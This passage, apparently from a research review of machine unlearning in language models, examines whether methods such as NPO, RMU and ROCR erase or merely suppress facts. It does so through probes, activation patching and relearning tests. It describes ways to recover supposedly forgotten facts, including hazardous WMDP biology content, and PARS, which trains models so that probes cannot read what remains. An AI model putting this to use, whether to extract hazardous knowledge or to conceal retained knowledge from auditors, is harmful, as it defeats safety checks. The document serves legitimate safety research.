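ROCR, the method that Ye and colleagues propose as a remedy for form dependence, changes the network even earlier, at the point where it recognises the subject. It makes the model treat "Stephen King" as though it had read another name, such as "Donald Trump". The procedure takes three steps and no gradient training:

1. Run five sentences containing "Stephen King" through the model and average the coefficients of one feed-forward layer at the name's last token. Call this vector $k_f$.
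2. Average the internal state $h_f$ at that token, do the same for the replacement name to get $h_t$, and take the difference $R=h_t-h_f$.
3. Change the layer's second weight matrix so that it adds $R$ whenever it meets $k_f$ and does as little as possible otherwise.

For the last step, a projection $P$ removes the directions that the layer uses for ordinary text, estimated from 100,000 Wikipedia entries. The formula that Ye and colleagues give for the weight change simplifies to

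$$\Delta=\frac{R\,(Pk_f)^\top}{1+\|Pk_f\|^2}$$

For any coefficients $k$, the layer's output then shifts by $R$ times $\frac{k\cdot Pk_f}{1+\|Pk_f\|^2}$. If $\|Pk_f\|^2$ is 9, the output at the name shifts by 90% of the intended amount. It shifts by nearly as much in a different sentence about King if that sentence produces similar coefficients at his name. The words after the name cannot affect those coefficients, so the change should carry over to other wordings.

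The table compares ROCR with gradient ascent and NPO on the four question forms. Each figure is the percentage fall in the correct answer's probability on the forget set minus the fall on the retain set, which largely cancels out general damage to the model.

| Model and method | Question | Fill-in-the-blank | Multiple choice | Letter by letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, gradient ascent | 34 | 28 | 12 | 10 |
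| Llama 3, NPO | 40 | 32 | 13 | 12 |
| Llama 3, ROCR | 68 | 52 | 21 | 27 |
| Mistral, gradient ascent | 26 | 25 | 2 | 13 |
| Mistral, NPO | 26 | 24 | 3 | 8 |
| Mistral, ROCR | 52 | 38 | 17 | 25 |

ROCR has a larger effect in every form, but forgetting still depends on the form. On Llama 3, its effect on multiple choice is 31% of its effect on plain questions, the same proportion as for NPO. ROCR is clearly more even on multiple choice only on Mistral, where the proportion is 32%, compared with 11% for NPO. Guessing sets a floor on the multiple-choice scores, and they may also be limited because the options and the rest of the question can point to the answer without the name.

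On Llama 3, Ye and colleagues found that forgetting first improved and then declined as they made the change in deeper layers, with the best results in fairly shallow ones. This fits the account of recall, because the network has not yet assembled the name in the earliest layers and has already begun to retrieve facts about King in later ones. Redirecting the name to random noise worked only slightly less well than redirecting it to a real person, so most of the effect comes from losing the link to King and not from a competing answer.

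ROCR also separates carry-over to other wordings from removal of the fact, which the debate tends to conflate. When asked for King's first novel, one redirected model named "The Art of the Deal". The later layers that connect King with his novels were unchanged, but the model's processing of his name no longer led to them. A change early in the network can thus carry over to many wordings while only suppressing the fact. Carry-over shows only that the change came before the routes for different wordings divide.

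### Maps that mislead

Choosing where to train helps only if researchers can find the right place. Boglioni and colleagues cite two studies, by Hase and colleagues (2023) on editing and by Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) on unlearning, in which success did not depend on changing the parameters that localization methods had identified. *Mechanistic Unlearning* partly confirms this. Training the parts that causal tracing selected often worked no better than training the whole model, and sometimes worse. The paper attributes this to such methods favouring parts with a strong effect on the output, which are mostly extraction parts, and missing the more diffuse lookup. That would make the failure specific to one kind of localization method.

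Even a good map of the connections that matter for a task may go out of date during training. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly traced these connections while they fine-tuned Mistral and Llama 3, and added up how much each connection's causal effect had changed. The connections shifted substantially, even for tasks the model had already mastered. Freezing the parts that the original map leaves out hinders training if the model would otherwise have learned to use them.

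On arithmetic, training only the 800 parts on the map worked better than training everything, but no better than training 800 parts chosen at random. A map drawn after an unrestricted training run and then used in a fresh run worked clearly better. This helps explain the failure, but it is not a practical remedy, because it requires doing the unrestricted training first.

Facts seem to be a more favourable case, because feed-forward parts moved less than attention parts. Chen and colleagues also tested unlearning on WMDP's biology questions. Unrestricted training lowered accuracy on those questions to 31.5%, with accuracy on other questions at 46.7%. Training only random parts gave 28.4% and 44.1%, and training only the mapped parts gave 26.4% and 45.7%. The mapped parts therefore did better than random ones on both measures, but only by about two points. Much of the extra forgetting relative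 to unrestricted training came from training fewer parts.

The results on athletes are harder to dismiss that way, since random selections of the same size did not carry over to multiple choice. One difference is that Guo and colleagues mapped a stage of recall in feed-forward layers, whereas Chen and colleagues mapped a whole circuit, including the attention parts that move most. If this explains their different results, maps should be least reliable for models such as Qwen, in which attention holds more of the factual associations.

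## Whether the fact can still be read from internal states

A model that no longer gives Stephen King's birth year may still retrieve it while processing a question about him. If so, the year is in the vectors passed between layers, and something later in the network keeps it out of the answer. If no layer contains the year, training may have erased the stored fact. Reading internal states should therefore help distinguish suppression from erasure, as long as the reading method does not supply the fact itself.

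### Four ways to read an internal state

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's internal states. Researchers train it on states from many inputs with known labels, then test it on new inputs. Google DeepMind's team used this method to read athletes' sports from Pythia. Linear probes suit questions with a few possible answers, but they are less useful for names or dates that each occur only once.

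The logit lens, used in several experiments above, multiplies an intermediate state by the model's own output matrix. It needs no training, so it cannot learn answers from the forget set. However, the output matrix is suited to states from the last layer. If unlearning has shifted the intermediate states into other directions, the lens can miss a fact that later layers could still use.

A generative probe replaces the output matrix with one trained for a particular layer and generates a whole answer token by token. It can adapt to shifted states and produce any name or date. However, researchers have to train it on questions and answers from the forget set, so it may learn some of the facts from this training.

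Cross-model patching copies an internal state from one model into another, which then finishes the computation. The experiment by Kim and colleagues showed that a state from the original model can already contain the answer. The more informative test is therefore to copy the unlearned model's state into the original model and check whether the original can still answer.

A successful reading shows that a state contains something from which the reader can produce the answer, but not that the model itself uses that information. A failed reading may only mean that the reader was unsuitable.

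### A proof that information can stay hidden

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove that a model's output can reveal almost nothing about an answer while its last internal state still contains it. They write that state as

$$R=r_0+(\mu_S+\zeta)\,v+\xi$$

Here $r_0$ is the average state, $v$ is a fixed direction, and $\mu_S$ is the average position along $v$ when the correct answer is $S$. The term $\zeta$ is random noise with variance $\tau^2$, and $\xi$ is the part of the state at right angles to $v$.

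Probabilities depend only on the differences between token scores. If a move along $v$ raises every token's score by the same amount, the output does not change. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how far the output matrix departs from this equal shift. The theorem then gives two bounds:

$$I(S;R)\ge\tfrac12\log\!\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right),\qquad I(S;Z\mid C)\le\varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}(\mu_S)$$

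$I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. $Z$ is the output token, $C$ is the prompt, and $N(\mu_S)$ measures the spread of $\mu_S$ and equals its variance if it is normally distributed. If $\mu_S$ is normally distributed with variance 15, the noise has variance 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the state contains at least 2 bits about the answer and the output at most about 0.002. The bound for the state does not depend on $\varepsilon$, so making the output less sensitive does not change it.

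The theorem shows that a model could contain a fact hidden in this way, but it does not show that unlearning produces such a model. Hong and colleagues found that unlearning hardly changes the output matrix, so training would have to move the fact into a direction that already has no effect on that matrix's output. The likelihood-based losses do not favour this over removing the fact.

The two quantities also fit real models poorly. The theorem assumes a state with added random noise, but in a transformer the prompt completely determines the state. Once the prompt is fixed, the output cannot add information about the correct answer, so the leakage measure is zero even for a model that answers every question correctly.

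The measure for the internal state has the opposite weakness, because it counts any model that produces a different state for each question as having complete information about the answers. Someone with a list of the answers could identify the question from the state and look the answer up. This is also true of a retrained model. For unlearning, it matters how much of the fact someone must already know to read it from the state.

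### Generative probes on three benchmarks

Reisizadeh and colleagues then trained generative probes on models after unlearning. For each layer, they started from the model's output matrix, trained it on 80% of the forget questions and tested it on the other 20%. They used a one-billion-weight Llama model for TOFU, Llama 2 for MUSE's news articles, and Zephyr for WMDP's biology questions, rewritten without answer options.

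On TOFU, for almost all methods, the probes recovered more from the hidden layers than the models gave in their answers. On the news articles, the models reproduced little of the original wording, but the probes recovered a significant amount of it from several layers. On the biology questions, models unlearned with gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO scored almost zero in their answers, but the probes still recovered substantial content.

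One news question is what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. After NPO the model answered 2004, and after SimNPO it answered 2000. Probes at layer 28 of both models gave 2005.

The contrast between hidden knowledge and suppressed output is weaker on TOFU and on the news questions than in this example. The table shows how well the models themselves answered the forget questions, first with a single answer and then with the best of 64 randomly sampled answers. It also includes PARS, a remedy that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, which is discussed below.

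| Method | TOFU, one answer | TOFU, best of 64 | News, one answer | News, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.7 | 84.3 | 63.7 | 96.4 |
| Gradient difference | 22.4 | 80.5 | 53.4 | 93.2 |
| NPO | 18.6 | 75.9 | 41.3 | 90.9 |
| SimNPO | 15.6 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 92.0 |
| PARS | 13.0 | 73.7 | 40.1 | 80.6 |

After NPO, the model kept about two-thirds of the original model's score on both sets of questions, so much of what a probe could read from its internal states still showed in its answers.

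### What the probe can learn by itself

A probe of this kind is large, with about 131 million weights for Llama 2 (a 32,000 by 4,096 matrix). On TOFU, a random split puts about 16 of each author's 20 questions in the probe's training set and about four in its test set. The probe could learn an author's nationality and genre from the training questions and use them to answer the test questions.

A probe can also repair damage unrelated to the forgotten facts. NPO lowered word-for-word recall of the news articles to 0.3, far below the retrained model's score of about 20. A probe that only restored ordinary news prose, with its predictable phrases, would therefore raise the score towards 20 without finding any trace of the articles.

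The remedy is to train the same kind of probe on a retrained model. Suppose the probe answers 45% of the test questions from the unlearned model's states and 30% from the retrained model's. Only the 15-point difference is evidence that something survived unlearning. Reisizadeh and colleagues compare their probes with the original model and with the unlearned models' own outputs, but not with a retrained model. Their results make it likely that some information survived, especially where the output score is near zero, but do not show how much.

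Failed probes need the same caution, because a stronger probe may find information that a linear probe missed. RMU, which pushes internal states in a random direction, had done well in earlier tests with linear probes. It also lowered accuracy on the multiple-choice biology questions to 31.2%, compared with 42.5% for NPO. Yet generative probes recovered more from the RMU model than from the others.

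### Training against the probe

If readable states help the model to give forgotten answers in unusual circumstances, removing the readable information should make those answers harder to obtain. PARS, short for Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression, tries to do this by adding a probe term to NPO with a retain term:

$$\min_\theta\left[L_f(\theta)+\alpha L_r(\theta)-\frac{\beta}{|P|}\sum_{l\in P}L_l\big(\theta,\phi_l^*\big)\right]$$

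$L_f$ and $L_r$ are the forget and retain losses, $P$ is a set of layers (four of the model's 16 on TOFU), and $\phi_l^*$ is the probe that best predicts the forget texts from layer $l$ of the current model. Training the model makes even this probe predict those texts poorly.

The effect on answers was modest. As the table shows, the best-of-64 score on the news questions was 80.6 for PARS and 90.9 for NPO, but on TOFU the scores differed by only about two points. After Reisizadeh and colleagues briefly retrained the models on part of the forget set, recall of the news articles was lower for PARS than for NPO (26.8 compared with 41.5), but on TOFU both scored 20.4. The readable information may therefore contribute to leakage on the news articles, but there is little evidence that it does on TOFU.

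PARS may also have made the forget texts too improbable. One test measures, in standard deviations, how unusual the least likely tokens of a forget text are for the model. On TOFU, the average was −1.8 for the original model, −3.6 after NPO and −104.6 after PARS. A model never trained on these texts would be unlikely to score that low. Because PARS trains against one type of probe at chosen layers, a different method of reading the internal states might still detect what these probes miss.

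### Patching the unlearned model's states into the original

Unlike the generative probes, the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS) has a retrained baseline. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* defines the score using the original model, the unlearned model and a retrained model. All three process the same question and the opening of the correct answer, such as "The author's full name is". The test covers only the tokens that carry the fact.

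In the first stage, the researchers copy the retrained model's state at one layer into the original model, at the positions from which it predicts those tokens. They record how far the average log-probability of the $T$ tokens falls:

$$d_l^{\,\text{ret}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\log p_{\text{original}}(y_t)-\log p_{\text{patched},\,l}(y_t)\big)$$

A large fall means that the original model's state at this layer contained something about the fact that the retrained model's state lacks. Layers where the fall is 0.05 or less do not count. The second stage repeats the procedure with the unlearned model's states and gives $d_l^{\,\text{unl}}$. The score for the fact is

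$$\text{UDS}=\frac{\sum_l d_l^{\,\text{ret}}\,r_l}{\sum_l d_l^{\,\text{ret}}},\qquad r_l=\min\!\left(1,\max\!\left(0,\frac{d_l^{\,\text{unl}}}{d_l^{\,\text{ret}}}\right)\right)$$

Suppose two layers count. In the first, the retrained model's states lower the log-probability by 0.5 and the unlearned model's states lower it by 0.1, a ratio of 0.2. In the second, the drops are 1.5 and 0.9, a ratio of 0.6. Weighting each ratio by the retrained model's drop gives an average of 0.5.

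The researchers checked the scale with models that had seen only part of the forget set. A one-billion-parameter model trained without a tenth of it scored 0.153, and one trained without half of it scored 0.496. The 0.77 threshold mentioned under the fifth view comes from comparing 30 models trained with the forget set and 30 trained without it. When one model was picked at random from each group, the one trained without the forget set scored higher 97% of the time.

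A measure of similarity between two models' states did so in only 65% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. This is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the late divergence that Xiang and colleagues found, since they measured similarity and did not try to read the facts.

### Scores by method

On TOFU with the one-billion-parameter Llama model, the best settings by the usual criteria scored 0.515 for gradient difference, 0.619 for NPO and 0.739 for SimNPO. All three scores are below the 0.77 boundary, although NPO exceeded it at a higher learning rate, as described under the fifth view.

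Such intermediate scores imply that the facts in the forget set are neither all intact nor all erased. A score of about 0.5 could come from a model that has completely lost half its forget set and kept the rest, or from one in which every fact is half as readable as before. Distinguishing these cases requires scores for individual facts.

Complete suppression near the output can also produce an intermediate score. The table gives values from *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* for one fact, the genre "historical fiction", in a model trained with DPO to prefer "I don't know". The last two columns show the share erased, as measured by patching and by the logit lens, with the same retrained model as the standard.

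| Layer | Fall with the retrained model's state | Erased share, patching | Erased share, logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| 15 (last) | 1.713 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Whole score | | 0.209 | 0.801 |

The score gives late layers the most weight. If unlearning left the states in these five layers unchanged through layer 13 and completely removed the answer from the last layer, the score would be 0.40. If it also removed the answer from layer 13, the score would be 0.71. NPO's average of 0.619 could therefore come from facts that the network still retrieves normally and then suppresses in the last layers. The averages can't show whether this happens, but the shares for each layer could.

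The same example shows how the logit lens can mislead. When the output matrix is applied to the middle layers, they seem to have lost the answer entirely. But the original model's later layers could still produce the answer from those states, so the states held it in a form that the output matrix could not decode. The unlearned model's own output also retained the answer. At the last layer, the log-probability per token had fallen by 0.436, which leaves the tokens with about 65% of their original probability, compared with 18% for the retrained model. The example is therefore good evidence against the lens, but it does not show a model retaining a fact that is missing from its output.

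### Which position and which opening

Like the comparison by Xiang and colleagues, UDS covers only states from which the model predicts the answer. In "Stephen King was born in", for example, it covers the state at "in" but not the one at "King". A low share in the middle layers means that information about the year has reached "in". A high share could mean that the network no longer retrieves the year at "King", or that it still retrieves the year there but attention no longer brings it to "in". The second case is suppression as the third view describes it, but UDS would count it as erasure.

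The supplied opening of the answer also matters, and may explain why UDS differed so much between question types in a model fine-tuned to reply "I don't know", which is not likelihood-based unlearning. The average UDS was 0.624 for yes-or-no questions, but below 0.05 for names, book titles, biographical details and descriptions. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* suggests that "I don't know" negates a yes-or-no answer and so changes deeper layers.

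A simpler possible cause is that "Yes" is the first word of an answer, where the model has learned to begin its refusal. For a name, the test supplies "The author's full name is" and so skips the place where a refusal would begin. Similarly, Yoon and colleagues found that supplying the template after gradient ascent brought back most of the names. Scores on one type of question may therefore be a poor guide to scores on another, even within one model.

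A retrained model is rarely available for real facts. The second stage can run without one, and across 150 unlearned models its ranking agreed almost perfectly with the full score (a rank correlation of 0.994). It can show that one method erases a fact more deeply than another, but without the first stage there is no threshold for counting the fact as erased. Someone who asked for a phone number to be removed could therefore not learn whether it was gone.

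### Recognising the forgotten texts

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, also include a retrained model, but they train linear probes to predict whether a text belongs to the forget set, which is more general than predicting an answer.

One probe reads the final layer of the original model and another reads the final layer of the unlearned model. The probes are trained to make similar predictions for each text. The information both can then provide about whether a text is in the forget set is called residual knowledge. Information available only from the original model counts as unlearned. If forget texts and other texts are equally common, telling them apart perfectly would provide 1 bit of information.

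On TOFU, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model had 0.41 bits of residual knowledge after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.14 after SimNPO. A retrained model had 0.002, so the probes were not simply detecting the texts' subject matter. Goel and colleagues also tested a smaller Llama model, about the same size as the one used for UDS, which allows a rough comparison.

| Method | UDS (higher means more erased) | Residual knowledge, small model | Residual knowledge, large model |
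|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.515 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.739 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.667 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The two measures rank the three likelihood-based methods in the same order. They differ on RMU, which has the least residual knowledge but only the second-highest UDS. RMU was also the method most exposed to the generative probes, though these were run on a different benchmark.

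The amounts in bits are rough. Residual and unlearned knowledge should add up to the information in the original model, so their sum should be the same for every unlearning method. In the larger Llama model, the sum ranges from 0.63 bits for gradient ascent to 0.89 for RMU. Differences of a few hundredths of a bit therefore mean little.

Recognising a text is also different from knowing its facts. A model may process questions about a forgotten author in a distinctive way without containing the answers. This could be a side effect of unlearning, because the two probes can make the same predictions from different traces. Side effects cannot explain the whole ranking, since RMU should leave the clearest mark but has the lowest residual knowledge score. But the score is still only indirect evidence about any particular fact.

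### The direction of a name

In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) try to detect knowledge without training a probe. They run a question about Harry Potter through the model, run it again with the names replaced by invented ones, and subtract the second internal state from the first. They argue that if the model knows the subject, the differences for many questions should point in similar directions.

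They average the differences in ten batches and measure how far apart the resulting directions are. With $\bar c$ for the mean cosine similarity between pairs of batches, the scatter is

$$D=2-2\bar c$$

The scatter is 0 when all the directions agree and 2 when they are unrelated. In Llama 3, it was 0.423 for Harry Potter and 1.268 for TOFU's invented authors, whom the model had never encountered. The measure separated the two subjects in all ten models tested.

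A weakness of that result is that the differences would probably scatter more for TOFU even in a model that knew all the authors. The Harry Potter questions share one set of characters and always replace "Harry Potter" with the same invented name, while the 100 TOFU questions concern many authors, each with a different replacement. Repeating the measurement on a model that has been taught the TOFU facts would show how much of the gap comes from knowledge.

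The table shows the scatter before and after gradient ascent. In every case, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell to zero.

| Model | Harry Potter | Star Wars | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.507 → 0.717 | 0.516 → 0.521 | 0.379 → 0.598 |
| Llama 3 | 0.594 → 0.534 | 0.529 → 0.797 | 0.416 → 0.750 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.534 → 0.275 | 0.557 → 0.417 | 0.395 → 0.284 |

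Peleg and colleagues describe the geometry in Llama 3 as nearly unchanged and conclude that gradient ascent suppresses outputs but leaves the concept largely intact. Their figures support this for Harry Potter but not for Star Wars or Shakespeare, where the scatter rose by at least half. In Qwen, the scatter fell for all three subjects, which by their reasoning would mean that unlearning had strengthened the model's knowledge of them.

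An intact pattern did not make the facts recoverable either. When the researchers tried to restore the answers by adding a subject's direction back into the internal states, they got almost no correct words from any of the nine models. Gradient ascent ran without a retain term here, so the models may have been too damaged to answer.

The NPO runs add no useful evidence. The loss printed in the paper has a negative exponent where NPO has a positive one, and minimising it would make the forget texts more likely. In seven of the nine NPO runs, the overlap with the correct answers did rise.

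Across all the unlearned models, more scatter correlated with less recovery when the prompt included example questions and answers (rank correlation of −0.51), but a related measure of spread correlated with more recovery when the researchers altered the internal states (0.48). Because the direction of the correlation changes with the method of attack, spread cannot yet serve as a general sign that a fact survives.

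### From the trained question to other wordings

On TOFU, the probes and UDS read states produced by the questions used in unlearning. If the fact is readable there, it has survived in the model's processing of the trained wording. None of these readings shows that the model uses the same information to answer a paraphrase or a multiple-choice item. On the sixth view, the model could answer a paraphrase from a separate trace, even if the readable one played no part in the answer.

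The news articles in MUSE come closer to testing this, because the unlearning used running prose and the probes used the model's internal states as it processed questions. But after NPO the model still answered many of those questions, so it is unsurprising that the probes found the answers in those states.

UDS would be more informative if it were measured separately for the trained wording and for wordings that training never used. The table gives the erased share expected in the middle layers after different changes. These values apply if each change is complete and the model still answers the other wordings wherever their erased share is low.

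| What unlearning did | Trained wording | Other wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Erased the lookup that all wordings share | High | High |
| Stopped attention from extracting the fact in the trained wording | High | Low |
| Suppressed the answer to the trained wording in the last layers | Low | Low |
| Erased a separate trace that only the trained wording used | High | Low |

Blocked extraction and an erased separate trace give the same pattern, so this test could not distinguish the third view from the sixth. Copying the unlearned model's internal state at the name into the original model might. If the original model can still complete "Stephen King was born in" with the correct year after the state at "King" is replaced, the year was still available there and training had only kept it from reaching the end of the sentence. The copying would have to cover all the layers in which attention reads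 from the name, or the original model could retrieve the year itself.

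## What the return of forgotten facts after further training shows

Suppose an unlearned model no longer gives Stephen King's birth year, and researchers then train it on the birthdays of other writers. If the model now answers "1947", it cannot have learned the year from the new material, which never mentions King, so the year must have survived in the weights. The return of forgotten content during further training, called relearning, can therefore be evidence of suppression even when no probe finds the fact.

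A forgotten fact that returns after further training may not have survived unlearning, because the new material can reveal the answer indirectly or make the model better at guessing. The control is to give the same training to a model retrained without the forgotten texts. Only facts that return in the unlearned model but do not appear in the retrained one count as having survived.

*Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) illustrates the need for this control with classifiers of handwritten digits. One classifier had unlearned the digit 3 through a counterpart of gradient difference. After its last layer was refitted on all ten digits, it recognised 96.8% of threes. Classifiers trained without any threes reached 95.3% after the same refitting, so the high score alone is not strong evidence that knowledge of the digit survived unlearning.

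Most studies of relearning in language models omit the control or use a substitute. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) includes it, but for knowledge-graph embeddings, which are much simpler models that store facts as vectors.

### Training on some forgotten facts and asking about others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed the test on which much of the later work builds. They start from a strict definition of removal. Had King been born in 1948, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different from what they are now. If $Y$ is the answer to a question, $\theta$ the original weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, the mutual information between the last two must vanish:

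$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

Nobody can calculate this for a language model, so they estimate it. They choose facts that are independent, meaning that knowing all the others does not help anyone guess the remaining one, and split them at random into two sets, $T$ and $V$. They unlearn both sets, train the model further on $T$ and ask about $V$. The measure is

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{, unlearned model after training on }T}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{, original model after training on }T}$$

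Three of their datasets cover knowledge from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU exam questions grouped by subject, and WMDP questions without the overlapping ones. The fourth consists of random birthdays for invented people, which they first taught the model. For each dataset, $T$ had 628 questions and $V$ had 157. The main model was Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, and the unlearning methods included gradient difference and RMU.

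Unlearning used prose, while the further training and the test used multiple-choice questions. Gradient difference still lowered multiple-choice accuracy, so its effect carried over to a format that the unlearning had not used. But for every method, further training on $T$ brought the recovery rate for pretrained facts to at least 88%, in runs where accuracy on the retain set had fallen by no more than 5%. Forgetting can evidently carry over to another format even when the facts are only suppressed, not removed.

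The recovery rate somewhat overstates the evidence for suppression because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 60% on four-option questions and the unlearned one returns to 52.8%, the recovery rate is 88%. But a model that knew nothing would score about 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 42%. Counting only the part of each score above 25%, the recovery rate is 79%, so guessing doesn't explain most of the return.

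The birthdays behaved differently, with a recovery rate below 35% after gradient difference. For this dataset, Deeb and Roger had a proper control, a model that had never learned any of the birthdays. Its best accuracy on $V$ after training on $T$ was 31.2%, which amounts to a recovery rate of about 31% if the original model answered nearly every question correctly. By this test, gradient difference had removed most of the birthdays. The facts did return with an earlier version of the dataset, which accidentally listed a few names twice with different birthdays. Removing the duplicates reversed the result, so flawed data can easily make this kind of test misleading.

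To check that the test detects suppression, the researchers built a model in which the facts were certain to survive unlearning. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and applied gradient difference to the second half. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 98% to 35%. Training on some of the forgotten birthdays then raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

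The result is harder to interpret when training on $T$ does not help with $V$. Training on $T$ helps with $V$ only if unlearning suppressed both by a common mechanism. If unlearning suppressed each fact in a different part of the network, restoring some facts would not restore the rest. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test could then miss facts that are still stored.

Forgotten facts can also return in ordinary fine-tuning. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), a model's recall of old facts collapsed while it learned new ones, then recovered even though the old facts never appeared again. According to the paper, an update that shifts old memories together only hides them, while one that moves them apart destroys them. A common shift leaves the facts distinguishable from one another, so reversing it for some could plausibly restore the rest.

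### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, call forgetting catastrophic if performance on the retain set collapses too, and reversible if brief further training restores performance on the forget set. In most of their runs, that training used the forget set itself, which could teach the content again, so their comparison of different training texts is more informative. It uses Yi, a model with six billion weights, after gradient ascent on 100 successive unlearning requests for scientific abstracts and computer code. Unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to zero.

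| Amount of new text, relative to the forget set | Forget texts | Retain texts | Unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

Even training on unrelated text eventually restored most of the accuracy. But gradient ascent had probably badly damaged the whole model, since accuracy on the retain set fell from 65.5% to 6.2% in a run with a slightly lower learning rate. Training on any ordinary text could repair general language ability, which is enough to predict much of an unseen abstract. Without a retrained model for comparison, it is unclear how much of the 65.7% reflects surviving memory of the forget set.

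The same unlearned model also scored almost zero on paraphrased prompts and after Xu and colleagues rounded its weights to 4 bits. Its forgetting did not depend on the wording of the prompt, but further training could reverse it. A model can fail on every wording because damage hides its knowledge without removing it.

With a much higher learning rate, the forgetting became irreversible. After gradient ascent and then training on the forget set, accuracy was only 2.1% on the forget set and 1.8% on the retain set. The model could not recover even the texts it was being shown, which suggests that unlearning had broken the network rather than removed specific facts.

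The most promising case combined gradient difference with WAGLE, a technique that updates only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 37.8% and recovered only to 46.9% after training on half of the retain set. Accuracy on the retain set fell from 65.5% to 55.9% and recovered to 58.3%. Xu and colleagues call this seemingly irreversible, and they are right to say "seemingly", because the facts may have failed to return only because the further training was too short. In the table, a small amount of retain text restored almost nothing, while a larger amount restored nearly everything.

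The speed at which content returns is also an imperfect measure of what survived. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), networks learned an artificial grammar and were then fine-tuned without some of its rules. The longer the fine-tuning lasted, the more training they needed to use those rules again. For the simplest rules, relearning took longer than learning from a random starting point, because the network first had to undo the suppression. Judged by relearning speed, a model that had kept such a rule could therefore appear to retain less of it than a model that had never learned it.

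Comparing relearning speeds can still be useful when the models behave alike at the start. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trains two students to imitate a model that never saw the forget set, one starting from the original model's weights and the other from random weights. The first student was not resistant to relearning, even though its outputs matched those of the model it imitated. The second relearned the forget set at about the same speed as that model. Because the students differed in their starting weights, something from the original weights evidently persisted in the first student despite the nearly identical outputs.

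### Same topic or same wording

If further training undoes suppression, the material that best restores a fact may indicate what unlearning suppressed. In the relearning half of their study, Yoon and colleagues started with models that had unlearned the full names of ten invented authors in TOFU. They trained some copies on other facts about those authors, such as their birthplaces and prizes, and other copies on questions asking for the full names of different authors. The first set mentions the ten authors' names, but neither set answers the questions that ask for those names.

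They measured how closely each set resembled the forgotten questions and answers in wording by

$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

Here $d$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into the other, and $|s|$ is a text's length. The name questions averaged 0.45, and the other facts about the same authors averaged 0.23.

In one comparison, the model gave up to eight of the ten forgotten names after training on name questions about other people, but none after training on facts about the right authors. The same contrast appeared with gradient ascent and NPO. A retrained model never answered a forgotten question with the right name after either kind of training, so the returned names are good evidence that they survived unlearning, though ten names are a small sample.

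Earlier work suggested that the topic of the training texts affects how much forgotten content they restore. In tests with the benchmark BLUR, which sorts training texts by their relevance to the forgotten content, the most relevant texts restored the most. Yoon and colleagues noticed that the sets of texts differed in size, so some models had received more training steps. When they equalized the steps and compared the best score each model reached during training, the more relevant texts lost most of their advantage. For Harry Potter, meaningless filler text restored about as much as passages about Harry did.

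Similar wording cannot fully explain those results. The BLUR sets have a similarity to the forgotten texts of between 0.18 and 0.23, no higher than that of the facts about authors that restored no names in TOFU. Training on the filler may instead have repaired general damage to the model. The BLUR score measures overlap with the original model's answers, which could rise merely because a model becomes fluent again.

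The TOFU result has a clearer explanation. Unlearning suppressed the stock phrasing of the answers more than it suppressed the names. Questions about other authors use the same phrasing, so training on them makes the opening of a forgotten answer likely again. The model then continues with the name, which had kept much of its probability. A retrained model can learn the same opening but never learned the name that follows. In the unlearned models, the gradients from name questions about other authors also pointed in much the same direction as those from the forgotten questions, while the gradients from other facts about the authors in the forgotten questions were less similar.

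Varying the questions before unlearning greatly reduced the return of forgotten names, and after 50 unlearning steps no name came back. Yoon and colleagues take this as a sign of deeper forgetting, but the test may also have become weaker, because variation lowered the similarity between the forgotten questions and the later training questions from 0.45 to 0.22. Training on material with so little similarity had failed to restore names even in models that still retained them. Still, the earlier finding that supplying the opening of an answer no longer brought back the names suggests that some forgetting was real.

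Two tests on pretrained knowledge support the same conclusion as the TOFU result, but they are harder to interpret. Training on trivia questions about other fictional worlds, such as the date of Frodo's birthday, restored answers about Harry Potter better than training on passages about him, even though the passages contained answers to five of the ten test questions. The scores sometimes exceeded those of the original model, so part of the gain probably came from learning to answer questions in general.

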